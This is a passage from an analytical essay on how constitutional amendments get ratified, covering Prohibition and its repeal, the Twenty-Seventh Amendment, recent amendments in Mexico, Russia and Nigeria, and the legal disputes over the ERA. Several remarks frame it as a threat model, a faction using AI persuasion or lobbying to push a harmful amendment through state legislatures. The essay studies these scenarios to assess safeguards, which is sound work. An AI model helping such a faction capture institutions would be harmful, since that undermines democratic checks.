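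Losing Ohio alone would not have undone the amendment, because many more than the required 36 states had ratified it. But opponents were seeking referendums in other states too, and the ruling made all of them pointless.

### Organization or a national shock

Okrent credits the League with the votes in Congress but not with the speed of ratification. He writes that what really carried the amendment through 46 states "had nothing to do with political organizing", and he credits the income tax, the women's suffrage movement and, above all, the First World War, which the United States entered in April 1917. Many of the big brewers were of German descent, and the grain they used could have fed soldiers. Humanities goes further and calls Prohibition unlikely without the war, because people with doubts kept quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. If this is right, the states ratified for much the same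 reason as in the earlier example, where a panic makes every state say yes at once.

The dates only partly support this explanation. By Davis's count, 26 states had some form of prohibition by April 1917, so the League had already won many states before the country went to war. But it needed 36, and only 13 of the 26 had tried anything as strict as the Eighteenth Amendment.

Most of the ratifications also came after the fighting had stopped. Fifteen states ratified during 1918, and the next 21 did so in the first sixteen days of January 1919, two months after the armistice. Many legislatures opened their regular sessions that month, which partly explains the speed of ratification. But many of these legislators had been elected on November 5, six days before the armistice, so wartime feeling may still have decided who won.

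The League also helped create the shock it benefited from. It had worked to ratify the income tax amendment. Although it couldn't have started the war, it was ready to use it, and it secretly instigated a Senate investigation of the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that opposed Prohibition. Wheeler told a colleague that he didn't want the League's part known. The hearings, which opened in September 1918, revealed that brewers had largely funded the Alliance and that beer money had secretly been used to buy newspapers.

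Ley and Clayton's explanation, the third, is that both parties wanted to be rid of the question. Prohibition divided the supporters of each, and neither party ever endorsed the amendment in its platform, although one or both had endorsed the other three amendments of the period. In the House, 69% of the voting members of each party supported it. Elections were close enough for a small bloc to decide them, so party leaders preferred to send the question to the states. This explains the votes in Congress better than the ratifications, because the state legislatures could not pass the question on to anyone else.

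In *The Prohibition-Repeal Amendments*, Munger and Schaller (1997) put the most weight on the weakness of the opposition. They compared states' support for Prohibition in 1919 with their support for repeal in 1933, and argue that citizens' preferences had not changed wholesale, but that alcohol producers had failed to mobilize effectively the first time. However, their 1919 figures count legislators' votes, while the 1933 figures count the public's, so part of the difference may come from who was voting.

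Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, because there was only one such campaign. It is also easy to give Wheeler too much credit. Schrad (2007) criticizes early histories for concentrating on particular leaders, and Wheeler himself is the source of several of the best stories about him. The evidence is thin, but organization plausibly explains why half the states were dry before the war, and the war explains why so many others went along. The war alone would probably have produced only temporary controls on grain, like those Congress passed in August 1917, and the League might have stalled a few states short of ratification without it.

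The campaign was expensive in either case. Spread over 48 states, $50 million a year is about $1 million per state, and 50,000 workers is about 1,000 per state. These figures include some work to elect members of Congress but exclude the previous two decades of work. Much of this was the part of the earlier cost formula that rises with each added legislature, although the churches and the central printing plant kept it down. The legislatures ratified almost together, but the League had paid most of this cost before the amendment reached them, over 25 years of winning them over town by town.

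### Repeal through a different body

By the late 1920s opponents of Prohibition had their own organization, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, backed by rich businessmen such as Pierre du Pont. Its allies first argued in court that an amendment limiting individual rights needed the approval of ratifying conventions, not legislatures. A federal judge struck down the Eighteenth Amendment in 1930 on similar grounds, but the Supreme Court reversed him the next year and held that Article V lets Congress choose between conventions and legislatures. The Association then asked Congress to choose conventions for repeal.

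Both party platforms of 1932 supported using state conventions. In the Senate debate, which Davis describes at length, supporters of conventions openly distrusted state legislatures. They argued that many members had voted dry for years and would find it hard to change, that some held what one senator called "a kind of hereditary seat", and that others might sell their votes to the drys during the seven years allowed for ratification. Senators who preferred legislatures objected mainly to the cost of special elections during the Depression. Thomas Walsh of Montana predicted that conventions would delay repeal by at least two years, but ratification took 288 days.

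Forty-three states held popular votes, and 38 of them then held conventions. Twenty-five states chose all their delegates in one statewide vote, so rural districts had no extra weight. Most ballots grouped the candidates by their position on repeal. More than 70% of voters nationally favoured repeal. The delegates did as the voters had asked, so the short conventions of 1933 in effect confirmed the results of referendums.

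The League's method did not work in such a vote. Its bloc could decide a race between two candidates who differed on many issues, but when the vote was only about alcohol, 6% of the voters had only 6% of the say. Schaller's *Democracy at Rest* uses county results to argue that conventions were chosen strategically, to improve the chances of repeal as well as its legitimacy. No one knows whether the legislatures would have refused to ratify repeal. Thirteen refusals would have been enough to keep Prohibition in force against the wishes of most voters, as the blocking view predicts of demanding rules. The wets had also seen an amendment against child labour fail in the legislatures a few years earlier.

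Even so, Congress couldn't bypass the legislatures completely, because each one had to pass a law setting up its state's election and convention. When Senator Alben Barkley asked what would happen if they refused, Walsh replied, "We could do nothing." New Mexico's legislature declared in advance that any attempt by Congress to dictate the procedure would be void. *Constitutional Choices* (2018), the published version of Ley and Clayton's study, argues that leaving the design to the states risked bringing back the rural bias but helped hold northern and southern Democrats together.

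Prohibition and its repeal each needed 36 states. Prohibition's supporters had to win over thousands of legislators. Repeal went to state conventions, so its supporters had to win a majority of voters in each state on a single question. A faction that controls Congress can choose legislatures if its AI is better at dealing with politicians, or conventions if its AI is better at mass persuasion. Requiring more states to ratify would not remove this choice. Requiring both a legislature and a convention to approve in each state would, though it would also have made Prohibition harder to repeal.

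### One man with a typewriter

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. James Madison drafted it, and Congress proposed it in 1789 alongside the Bill of Rights, with no deadline. Too few states ratified it, and nearly everyone forgot about it. Paulsen describes its revival in *A General Theory of Article V*. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a twenty-year-old student at the University of Texas, wrote a term paper arguing that the states could still ratify it. He got a C, then began writing to state legislators across the country from his home in Austin, on an IBM typewriter.

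Before Watson began, six states had ratified the proposal in its first years, followed by Ohio in 1873 and Wyoming in 1978. About thirty more legislatures ratified it over the next decade. Public anger at Congress over repeated late-night pay rises, and then over a scandal about bounced cheques, helped Watson. Five states ratified in May 1992 alone, and on May 7 Michigan became the 38th, which surprised Congress. Within two weeks the Senate had voted 99 to 0 and the House 414 to 3 to accept the amendment.

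Stamps for a letter to each of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators would have cost about $2,100 at the 1991 rate of 29 cents. Ten rounds would have cost about $700 for each of the thirty legislatures. By comparison, the League spent roughly $1 million per state in one year.

Watson's campaign was cheap mainly because almost nobody opposed it. A state legislator who voted to restrain congressional pay gave up nothing and pleased the voters, and Paulsen suggests that many of the ratifications were perhaps mostly symbolic. In the vote-buying models, the price of winning depends on what the opponents can spend, and here they spent nothing. Watson also only had to tell legislators about an amendment they were already glad to ratify.

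Still, his success is some evidence against the added-cost view. Thirty legislatures ratified the amendment in public over ten years, while most experts treated its revival as a curiosity. Anyone who wanted to block it had plenty of time and needed only thirteen states. A faction with a harmful amendment that looked harmless might benefit from the same inattention, especially if it spread its campaign over many years and avoided press coverage.

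A language model could now write letters like Watson's to every state legislator in an afternoon. The League's work would be much harder to copy, because the League had voters in many districts who would turn against a legislator over one issue, and the legislators knew it. A faction seeking an amendment that people had reason to fight would have to find such voters, or persuade people to vote that way, before its letters had much influence.

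## Whether legislatures decide separately when one party or network spans them

The Anti-Saloon League had to win over legislators from both parties, state by state. A governing party that already controls most regional legislatures can get an amendment ratified without doing this. Mexico, Russia and Nigeria have all sent major amendments to their regional legislatures since 2020. The results ranged from unanimous approval within days to refusal.

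| Amendment | Approvals needed | Approvals given | Time to reach the number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, elected judges (September 2024) | 17 of 32 | 23 within two days or so | About a day |
| Mexico, limits on court challenges (October 2024) | 17 of 32 | 23 within a day | Less than a day |
| Russia, more terms for Putin (March 2020) | 57 of 85 | 85 | About a day |
| Nigeria, money for local governments (2022–23) | 24 of 36 | 15 by January 2023 | Not reached |
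| Nigeria, state police (2026) | 24 of 36 | 36 | 37 days |

### Mexico's two amendments of 2024

On 11 September 2024 Mexico's Senate passed an amendment under which voters elect every federal judge, including Supreme Court justices. Mexico News Daily's *Senate approves AMLO's judicial reform to overhaul Mexico's judiciary* gives the vote as 86 to 41, one more than two-thirds of the senators present. The Week's *Mexico ratifies contentious judicial overhaul* reports that an opposition lawmaker defected before the amendment passed.

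The states were much easier. The ruling party, Morena, needed approval from 17 of the 32 state legislatures and controlled more than 20, so Mexico News Daily called their approval "essentially a fait accompli" before they had voted. Stars and Stripes (2024) counted 17 approvals by the next morning. The first 18 took 24 hours according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico's judicial reform bill approved by 18 state legislatures*, and 36 hours according to The Week. The lower house declared the amendment valid on 13 September with 23 approvals, according to its bulletin, Cámara de Diputados (2024).

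A second amendment followed in October, barring courts from hearing challenges to constitutional amendments. Federal judges had by then ordered at least two suspensions of the judicial reform, and Plaza de Armas' *Senado aprueba reforma de supremacía constitucional* describes the new amendment as a way to shield that reform. The Senate passed the amendment 85 to 41, again with one vote more than necessary, and the lower house passed it 340 to 133, according to Expansión (2024). The states took even less time than in September. Reforma's *Declaran validez de supremacía constitucional* (2024) reports 23 approvals in just under 22 hours, and Latinus (2024) puts the time at under 20. While the votes were still coming in, Aristegui (2024), in *Nueve congresos locales han aprobado reforma de supremacía constitucional*, asked whether the state legislators had read or discussed the text, and answered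 that nobody knew and it was clear only that they had voted for it.

Speed alone doesn't prove that the legislatures failed to decide independently. The president had proposed the judicial reform in February, so state legislators had months to make up their minds. But the October text went from the Senate's vote to the final declaration in six days.

The pattern of approvals is better evidence. Nine states are missing from the October list of 23, and seven of them (Aguascalientes, Chihuahua, Coahuila, Guanajuato, Jalisco, Nuevo León and Querétaro) had governors from opposition parties. Durango was the only other state with an opposition governor, and its legislature approved. Some of the nine may not have voted yet, but the governor's party still predicts almost the whole list.

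This is an example of the absorption rule. The main obstacle was Mexico's Senate, where the coalition had 85 votes and needed 86 if all 128 members attended, so one senator's decision mattered more than the decisions of 32 legislatures. That November, the Supreme Court fell one vote short of the eight it needed to strike down parts of the judicial reform. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, struck down the worst parts of the Forty-second Amendment.

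### Russia in March 2020

Russia's constitution requires the legislatures of two-thirds of the regions to approve an amendment, which meant 57 of 85 in 2020. On 11 March the upper house passed a package that would let Vladimir Putin stay in office until 2036, by 160 votes to 1 with three abstentions, according to The Moscow Times (2020). TASS, the state news agency, reports that the 57th region approved it on 12 March and the last, Adygea, on 13 March, with 45 members in favour and two abstaining. RFE/RL points out that the 85 include the legislatures Russia had imposed in Crimea and Sevastopol.

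The Khabarovsk region's legislature approved the package too, even though a different party, the Liberal Democratic Party, had won most of its seats in 2019. That party usually supported the president on matters he cared about, and the Russian authorities had a large say in who could stand for office. A regional politician who refused could not count on voters, courts or a rival party for protection.

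The Russian case is therefore weak evidence about competitive democracies, where opposing an unpopular president can win a legislator votes. By 2020 Putin already controlled the institutions that were supposed to check him. A ratification requirement is almost useless that late, but the case doesn't show whether one could have helped twenty years earlier.

### Nigeria's assemblies and their governors

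Nigeria's state assemblies do refuse amendments. In March 2022 the National Assembly approved a proposal to give local governments control of their own money by abolishing the joint accounts through which state governments handle it. PLAC's state-by-state list, *Status of Resolutions of the State Houses of Assembly* (2023), shows that 15 assemblies had approved the proposal, ten had refused, two had abstained and nine had sent in no result. Approval from all nine would have brought the total to the required 24. *Constitution Amendments* (Aborisade, 2023) lists the proposal among the nine, out of 44, that the assemblies had rejected.

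An earlier attempt, when Bukola Saraki was president of the Senate, had less support. BusinessDay reported that nine assemblies supported it and 27 rejected it. The 27 seem to include Lagos and Rivers, which took no part.

The refusals did not follow national party lines. Eight of the ten states that refused in 2022–23 had governors from the All Progressives Congress, the president's party. Positions also changed between the two rounds. Of the nine assemblies that supported local autonomy in the first round, only Bauchi, Cross River, Niger and Ogun had approved it again by January 2023.

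A better explanation is that governors wanted to keep control of local government. Carnegie Endowment's *Halting the Kleptocratic Capture of Local Government in Nigeria* (2022) examined 88 local elections over a decade and found that the governor's party made a clean sweep in all but six. It describes governors as directing the theft of local funds while state legislators tolerate it. The National Assembly's committee on the constitution, quoted by Daily Trust, accused some governors of turning assemblies into "political puppets". The committee was not neutral, because the assemblies were holding up its proposals. But the speaker of one assembly also recalled in 21st Century Chronicle that the assemblies had once voted against their own financial autonomy "at the behest of their governors".

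The assemblies didn't follow the governors on everything, however. In the 2022–23 round they voted 26 to 1 for financial independence for themselves and the state courts, and 27 to 0 for a power to summon the president and governors to answer questions. No governor had an obvious reason to want either. The votes fit a simpler pattern, in which state politicians accept amendments that give state institutions more power and often refuse those that take power away.

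The state police amendment of 2026 fits this rule too. Nigeria has a single national police force, and many governors had long wanted their own. In 2022, 25 states were holding back the whole package of amendments in a dispute over state police and local autonomy, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Constitution*. Four years later, 289 of the 290 members present in the House of Representatives voted for a state police bill. The bill would let governors appoint police commissioners, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports. The National Assembly announced on 16 September that it had sent the amendment to the states, according to allAfrica. By 23 October it had the 24 approvals it needed, as Premium Times' *State Police* (2026) reports, and Eboesomi's *State Police* (2026) gives the final count as all 36. Widespread kidnapping and banditry gave the assemblies another reason to approve, so the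 governors' interest doesn't fully explain the result.

Nigeria's assemblies are therefore a real obstacle to a faction in the capital that threatens the governors, but they would be a much weaker one if the faction offered the governors something. The faction would need a deal with about 24 governors, who could then get their assemblies to ratify the amendment. A single clause in the amendment could reward all of those governors.

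The local government dispute also supports the blocking view. After the assemblies refused, the federal government sued the states, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court ordered that the money go directly to elected local governments. A single court ruling gave the federal government much of what it could not get 24 assemblies to approve. Many Nigerians welcomed the ruling, but a faction with worse aims could also use a court to get around the assemblies.

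### The United States after the 2026 elections

Neither American party is close to Morena's position. According to NPR, Republicans held 28 legislatures and Democrats 18 before the November 2026 elections. Even with their likely new total of 24, Democrats would need 14 more to ratify an amendment alone, and Republicans, with 22, would need 16.

Blocking an amendment is far easier, because one chamber per state is enough. Democrats also won the lower houses of Georgia, North Carolina and Texas, so they control at least one chamber in 27 states. Republicans control at least one in 24 or 25, depending on the recount for North Carolina's senate. Each party could block an amendment with about half of the states where it controls a chamber.

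The same elections show how strongly national politics moves the states together. In *GOP Lost Over 600 Legislative Seats, Giving Democrats Extensive Power*, Nichanian (2026) found that Democrats gained seats in all 46 states that held regular legislative elections. Republicans lost a net 609 seats, which Nichanian attributes to anger at the Trump administration. In the 2018 midterms, during Trump's first term, Democrats gained only about 300 seats.

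Yet a swing that reached every state gave the Democrats only six more legislatures, because the states started from very different positions. Utah, for example, can move a long way towards the Democrats and still have a Republican legislature. Some of the protection was artificial. Nichanian writes that only aggressive gerrymanders (district maps drawn to favour one party) contained Republican losses in states such as Georgia and North Carolina. Still, a swing shared by every state can leave a faction unable to win 13 of them.

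Political scientists have documented this shift from local to national politics. Daniel Hopkins's *The Increasingly United States* (2018) showed that votes for governor had come to follow votes for president much more closely, while Americans paid less attention to state and local politics. Steven Rogers's *National Forces in State Legislative Elections* (2016) found that voters' opinion of the president affected their choice of state legislator more than their opinion of the legislature did. A state legislator who resists the national party therefore gets little credit for doing a good job at home. Madison relied on local interests to differ, and that safeguard is weaker if voters everywhere are mostly thinking about the same president.

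### Copied bills

Interest groups can also link legislatures by writing model bills, which are draft laws for legislators in many states to introduce as their own. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used computers to compare model bills with nearly a million state bills. They found that more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years were almost entirely copied from model bills, and that more than 2,100 of these became law. Some had misleading names, such as the Asbestos Transparency Act, which made it harder for people exposed to asbestos to win compensation.

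Legislatures with few resources copy the most legislation. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of businesses and mostly Republican legislators, did best where legislators had little time and few staff. Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray found a similar pattern in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), which measured how much text legislatures borrowed from other states' laws. Legislatures with too few staff to write their own bills probably also have too few to examine an amendment drafted elsewhere.

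But these networks mostly spread policies within one party. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim traced more than 700 state policies over seven decades. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had done so. Since then, it has been political alignment, by a wide margin. So a partisan group may get its bill through twenty friendly legislatures quickly and then make no progress in the others.

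Networks can cross party lines on subjects that voters don't notice. Legal experts drafted the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules on matters such as sales and payments, and every state has enacted at least most of it. Adoption took many years, and few people had a partisan reason to object. An amendment that looked equally technical could spread in the same way, as the Twenty-Seventh Amendment did with almost no opposition.

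### What makes a legislature refuse

Control by a rival party is the best predictor of refusal in Mexico and probably in the United States, provided the amendment divides the parties, which Prohibition did not. The rival party must also be able to refuse safely, and in Khabarovsk it could not. In Nigeria, the president's own party ran most of the states that refused, and the governor was usually the person who could end a legislator's career. A faction planning to capture 38 legislatures would want to know who holds that power in each one, since the party label is only a rough guide.

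Separate election dates give only limited protection. Mexico elected its Congress and 31 of its 32 state legislatures on the same day in June 2024, so the same surge of support for Morena shaped both. The exception, Coahuila's legislature, is missing from the October list, but the opposition governed the state, which is enough to explain the absence. In the United States, only Louisiana, Mississippi, New Jersey and Virginia elect their legislatures in odd-numbered years, far fewer than the 13 states needed to block an amendment. Staggered terms in many state senates add some delay, but the delay protects only if ratification continues past the next election, and the Twenty-Sixth Amendment was ratified in 100 days.

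A local interest can be enough by itself to make a state legislature resist an amendment, as in Nigeria, but only if the amendment threatens that interest. A state legislator loses nothing directly from an amendment that lets a president dismiss federal judges. The faction could also write an amendment so that state officials lose nothing or even benefit.

It is unclear whether legislatures decide more independently when their states raise their own money. Mexican states and most Nigerian states get the bulk of their revenue through the federal government, yet most Mexican legislatures approved within a day or two, while many Nigerian ones refused. Depending on federal money evidently doesn't force a state to comply, though Nigerian states may have been freer to refuse because their constitution entitles them to their share.

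Local media seem to matter somewhat. Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway found in 2018 that after a local newspaper closed, slightly fewer Americans split their votes between the parties. They studied elections for president and senator, so applying the finding to ratification votes is a guess. But if voters hear only national news, a legislator has less to gain by telling them why an amendment their party supports would be bad for their state.

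## Deadlines, withdrawn consents and late ratifications: the Equal Rights Amendment

Legislatures change their minds, as some of Nigeria's assemblies did about local government. An amendment rule therefore has to specify how long a ratification lasts and whether a legislature can withdraw (rescind) it. Article V specifies neither, and Americans have argued about both for half a century because of the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA). Its main clause would forbid the federal government and the states to deny anyone "equality of rights under the law" because of their sex. Thirty-eight states have voted to ratify the ERA, as many as Article V requires, but it still isn't part of the Constitution.

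### From 1972 to 2020

Congress proposed the ERA on March 22, 1972, by votes of 354 to 24 in the House and 84 to 8 in the Senate. The resolution, quoted in the Congressional Research Service report *The Equal Rights Amendment* (Shimabukuro 2023), made the amendment valid once three-fourths of the state legislatures ratified it "within seven years from the date of its submission", so the deadline was March 22, 1979.

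Hawaii ratified the amendment on the first day, and thirty states had done so by the end of 1973. Only five more followed, the last of them Indiana in January 1977. Nebraska, Tennessee, Idaho, Kentucky and South Dakota voted to rescind their ratifications. In October 1978 Congress extended the deadline to June 30, 1982, but no state ratified in the extra 39 months.

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment's ratification after 202 years gave the ERA's supporters a new strategy. Marshall (2026), in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*, traces this "three-state strategy" to a 1992 volunteer coalition and a 1997 article by three law students. The students argued that the 35 earlier ratifications could still be valid, so three more would be enough. Nevada ratified in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia on January 27, 2020, almost 48 years after Congress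 proposed the amendment.

### How opponents held the last fifteen states

The ERA looked certain to be ratified in 1972. Both parties' platforms endorsed it, and so did Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist from Illinois, founded STOP ERA in 1972. Her volunteers, many of them homemakers and churchgoers, wrote to state legislators, testified at hearings and brought home-baked bread to the capitols. They argued that the amendment would subject women to the military draft and take away wives' right to be supported by their husbands.

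Once 35 states had ratified, opponents had to stop 13 of the other 15 from ratifying, and defeating the amendment in one chamber of each was enough. So Schlafly could concentrate on a few undecided legislatures, where the votes were often close. In 1977 North Carolina's senate rejected the ERA by 26 to 24 and Florida's by 21 to 19. In 1980 the Illinois house voted 102 to 71 in favour, but needed 107 votes because it required three-fifths. Nine legislators voting differently, two each in North Carolina and Florida and five in Illinois, could therefore have completed the ratification if the other chambers in those states had agreed.

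Schlafly's success supports the earlier estimate that blocking an amendment takes far fewer resources than ratifying one, though it may not support the size of the difference. Her volunteer network defeated an amendment that most of the national political establishment supported. But blocking still took effort, and the network had members in the states concerned who knew their legislators. Many of those states were also Southern or had large Mormon populations, so their legislatures were already inclined to refuse.

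The amendment's failure had other causes too. In *Why We Lost the ERA* (1986), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued that support was broad but shallow, because many people who liked equal rights in principle didn't want much to change in practice. Wendy Murphy, a lawyer who is suing to have the ERA recognised, mentions another possible cause in *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants Equal Means Equal/Heroica Foundation, and Jacqueline Fenore* (2026). She notes that ratifications slowed after *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), in which four Supreme Court justices applied the strictest constitutional test to sex discrimination, though the Court settled on a weaker test three years later. The prospect of winning in court may have reduced support for the amendment in the legislatures by relieving the pressure on them to ratify.

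### May Congress set a time limit?

Congress first set a ratification deadline for the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition. A man held for transporting liquor argued that the whole amendment was void because Congress had no power to limit the states' time. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921). In a passage Gehring quotes, it reasoned that proposal and ratification are "succeeding steps in a single endeavor". The Court said ratifications should come close enough together to reflect what people across the country want at about the same time, and Congress may set a reasonable period to ensure this.

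Murphy replies that Article V contains no such power, and that the framers knew how to write a time limit because they gave the president ten days to sign or veto a bill. She also argues that the passage in *Dillon* doesn't bind later courts, since the states had ratified Prohibition long before its deadline. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because one of the prisoner's two claims was that the limit made the amendment void, and the Court rejected that claim by upholding Congress's power to set a limit.

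The Twenty-Seventh Amendment is a better argument against *Dillon*. The Court regarded that proposal as already too old to ratify in 1921, but Congress accepted it in 1992. The ruling and the amendment's acceptance are still compatible if Congress may set a time limit for ratification but doesn't have to.

Valame (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, raises a more serious objection. The government treats a deadline as part of the "mode of ratification", which Article V lets Congress choose even when a convention proposed the amendment. Under that reading, a hostile Congress could give a convention's amendment too little time to be ratified. *Dillon* requires the period to be reasonable, but it is doubtful that a court would enforce that.

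The doubt comes from *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), a case about the Child Labor Amendment, which Congress had proposed in 1924 without a deadline. Kansas rejected the amendment in 1925 and ratified it in 1937. Seven of the nine justices agreed that Congress, not the courts, should decide whether too much time had passed. The question depended on political, social and economic conditions that judges were badly placed to weigh. The ruling therefore carries the same risk as Pozen and Schmidt's proposal to let Congress settle disputes over an amendment's validity.

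### Does a limit outside the amendment's text bind the states?

Congress wrote the time limits for the Eighteenth, Twentieth, Twenty-First and Twenty-Second Amendments into the amendments themselves. From 1960 it put time limits in the introductory part of the resolution, often called the preamble, to keep the Constitution uncluttered. The ERA's limit is also in the preamble.

Murphy argues that states ratify only an amendment's text, so words outside the text can't restrict the states. She points out that in 1932 some members of Congress worried that a time limit placed outside the Twentieth Amendment's text would be "of no avail". Nevada and Illinois gave a similar reason when they ratified the Equal Rights Amendment after its deadline.

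The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the best reply in *Illinois v. Ferriero* (2023). It noted that Congress always uses that same introductory part to specify whether state legislatures or conventions will ratify an amendment. If nothing there had legal force, that choice would never have been binding.

Murphy's brief also contains an argument against her own position. She writes that the ERA lacked the votes in Congress until its sponsors added the deadline. If so, two-thirds of each house agreed to an amendment that would expire, and they might not have proposed one that had no time limit. The case for the deadline is stronger on this question.

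### May Congress move the deadline?

The extension passed by 233 to 189 in the House and 60 to 36 in the Senate, according to Shimabukuro. Two-thirds majorities would have required 282 and 64 votes, respectively. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman, who introduced the extension, called it an "insurance policy" against an arbitrary end to the debate. Its supporters could argue that a deadline outside the amendment's text is procedural, that Congress may adjust it by ordinary majority, and that *Coleman* leaves the timing to Congress.

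Opponents thought the extension changed the rules partway through, since 35 legislatures had ratified under a seven-year limit. One member of the House committee wrote that he opposed the extension because he supported the ERA. In *Idaho v. Freeman* (1981), a federal district judge held the extension invalid, partly because it had passed without two-thirds majorities. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal, but the new deadline then expired with no further ratifications, so the Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding it.

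Both sides have trouble taking a consistent position on the extension and the late ratifications. People who think the limit was only procedural can easily defend the extension, but they then have to explain why the states were free to ignore a procedure that Congress had set. Those who think it was an essential condition of the proposal can reject the late ratifications, but they have a harder time explaining how a simple majority could change that condition in 1978.

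Reviving an expired deadline is harder to defend than extending a current one. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in January 2020 that Congress couldn't revive an expired deadline, though it could propose the ERA again. The office added in 2022 that its opinion didn't prevent Congress from acting, as ABA Journal's *Backers of Equal Rights Amendment lose mandamus bid in DC Circuit* reports. In April 2023, 51 senators voted to take up a resolution declaring the ERA valid despite any time limit, but ending debate required 60 votes. In its *Equal Rights Amendment Petition*, Sign4ERA is still asking Congress to pass the resolution.

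### May a state take back its consent?

If an amendment needs the consent of 38 states at about the same time, as *Dillon* suggests, a state that has withdrawn its consent arguably shouldn't count. It also seems unfair to let a state ratify an amendment after rejecting it, as Kansas did, but not rescind after ratifying. The judge in *Idaho v. Freeman* accepted that states could rescind, but the Supreme Court's order left his ruling without force.

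On the other side, Article V mentions ratifying but not rescinding. Murphy points to the Fourteenth Amendment, which had the required 28 states in July 1868 only if Ohio and New Jersey were included. Congress counted both, even though they had voted to rescind. The precedent is weaker than it appears, because Alabama and Georgia also ratified that month, before the final proclamation, so the two doubtful states weren't needed. Murphy also argues that a ratifying convention can't rescind because it dissolves once it has voted, and that the framers wouldn't have silently given legislatures a power that conventions lacked. But a legislature continues to exist after it votes, which could be reason enough to treat it differently.

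Her practical argument is more persuasive. If states may rescind, nobody can be sure how many consents an amendment has until the last one arrives, and supporters must keep defending states they have already won.

The table shows how many valid ratifications the ERA has under each pair of answers.

| | Rescissions don't count | Rescissions count |
|---|---|---|
| Late ratifications don't count | 35 | 30 |
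| Late ratifications count | 38 | 33 |

The ERA reaches 38 states only if late ratifications count and withdrawals don't. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had supported the amendment for decades, objected to counting this way in 2020. She asked how anyone could count the latecomers and disregard the states that had changed their minds, and said she would prefer to start over.

### Patient factions and fast ones

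A deadline protects against a faction that can wait and needs only brief periods of influence, one state at a time. Suppose each state that hasn't ratified has an independent 5% chance of doing so in any year, and no state can rescind. After seven years, about 15 of the fifty states will have ratified, and there is almost no chance that 38 have. Without a deadline, the expected number reaches 38 after about 28 years, and after fifty years success is more than 99.9% certain, even though on average no more than two or three states would have been willing to ratify in any given year.

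Rescission can offset this if states use it. If each ratifying state also had a 5% chance of rescinding in any year, the number of consents would settle at around 25. The chance of finding at least 38 at any given moment would be about one in 6,500, the same as getting at least 38 heads in 50 coin tosses. But if states rescinded only a third as often as they ratified, the number would stay around 37 or 38, and the amendment would eventually pass. Legislators seldom revisit a vote that their predecessors took decades ago, so a deadline is more dependable protection against a faction that is willing to wait.

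A deadline does little against a fast campaign. According to the dates in Gehring, the states ratified every amendment except the Twenty-Seventh in less than four years, so a seven-year limit wouldn't have stopped any of the others. A faction whose AI let it campaign in every state at once would probably be fast too. Rescission wouldn't help much either, because a state can't undo an amendment by itself once the 38th state has ratified. Legislators who had voted for a misleading text would have to discover their mistake before then, within weeks or months.

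A right to rescind also gives opponents of an honest amendment more states to target. The ERA's opponents could try to undo any of its 35 ratifications as well as keep the 15 states that had refused from ratifying. Rescinding is harder than refusing, because both chambers normally have to vote to rescind, while either one can block ratification by doing nothing. But a faction with much better AI might be able to attempt it with little effort in every state that had ratified an amendment restraining that faction.

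### The officer who certifies

Under federal law, the Archivist of the United States must publish and certify an amendment after receiving official notice that the states have adopted it "according to the provisions of the Constitution". This apparently clerical job depends on someone deciding whether the states have met those provisions.

The Archivist's office hasn't been consistent. According to Murphy's brief, the Archivist wrote in 2012 that his office publishes an amendment once it has at least 38 ratifications, and that it doesn't accept later rescissions. This encouraged ERA supporters to seek ratification in Nevada, Illinois and Virginia. But shortly before Virginia voted in 2020, the office announced that, unless a final court order directed otherwise, it would follow the Justice Department's opinion that the ERA had expired, so executive branch lawyers had in effect made the decision.

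Virginia, Nevada and Illinois sued to make the Archivist certify the ERA. The district court dismissed the case, holding that the refusal had not injured the states because certification is a formality with no legal effect. It added that the ratifications had come too late, and that the Archivist didn't have to "rubberstamp" every ratification a state sent. Virginia dropped out in 2022. In *Illinois v. Ferriero* the D.C. Circuit ruled against the other two states because they had no "clear and indisputable" right to certification. Judges appointed by Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden sat on the panel. Their decision left open whether the ERA is valid, since the states could have a right to certification that was still open to dispute.

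On December 17, 2024, Archivist Colleen Shogan and her deputy declared that they could not legally publish the ERA (National Archives, *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process*, 2024). A month later President Biden announced that he believed it had met every requirement to become the Twenty-Eighth Amendment. But he didn't ask the Archivist to certify it (Bomboy, *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment*, 2026), and a president has no formal part in the process. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Shogan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting Archivist, which made a member of the president's cabinet responsible for certifying any amendment the states ratified.

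Two lawsuits have since tested the ERA through the military draft, for which only men must register. Vikram Valame, who represented himself, claimed that he had lost a government internship because he hadn't registered. The Ninth Circuit's *Valame v. Trump* (2025) rejected his ERA claim in a few lines, because three-fourths of the states had not ratified by June 30, 1982, and because the Archivist had not published or certified the amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on June 22, 2026 (*No. 25-1259*), which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

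In the other case, the campaign group Equal Means Equal sued in Massachusetts alongside a young woman whom the Selective Service System had refused to register. Judge William Young dismissed their ERA claim at a hearing on March 24, 2026. According to the plaintiffs' account, he considered himself bound by earlier decisions (Marshall 2026, *Update on Today’s ERA Hearing*). He dismissed the rest of the case on April 21 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Equal Means Equal v. Trump*). The plaintiffs have appealed to the First Circuit, where Murphy filed their brief on August 3.

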